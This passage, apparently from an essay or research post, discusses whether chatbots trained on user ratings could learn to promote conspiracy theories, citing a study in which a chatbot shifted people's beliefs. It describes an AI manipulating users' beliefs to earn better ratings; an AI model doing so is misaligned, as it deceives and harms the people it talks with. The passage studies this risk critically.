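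A system trained on such ratings might therefore learn to promote conspiracy theories, like the one that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Whether it would have an incentive to change people's beliefs depends on why the ratings were higher. People may have rated the chatbot well because it had convinced them, or because a conspiracy makes for a more entertaining conversation whether or not they believe it. Costello and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so their result shows that a chatbot can change people's beliefs but is only weak evidence that training would give it an incentive to do so.

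The effect on belief was also easier to undo than Bob's conversion, since a later correction reversed it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. It is less clear what would count as a correction for someone who has come to want an AI companion, since that desire need not rest on a false belief.
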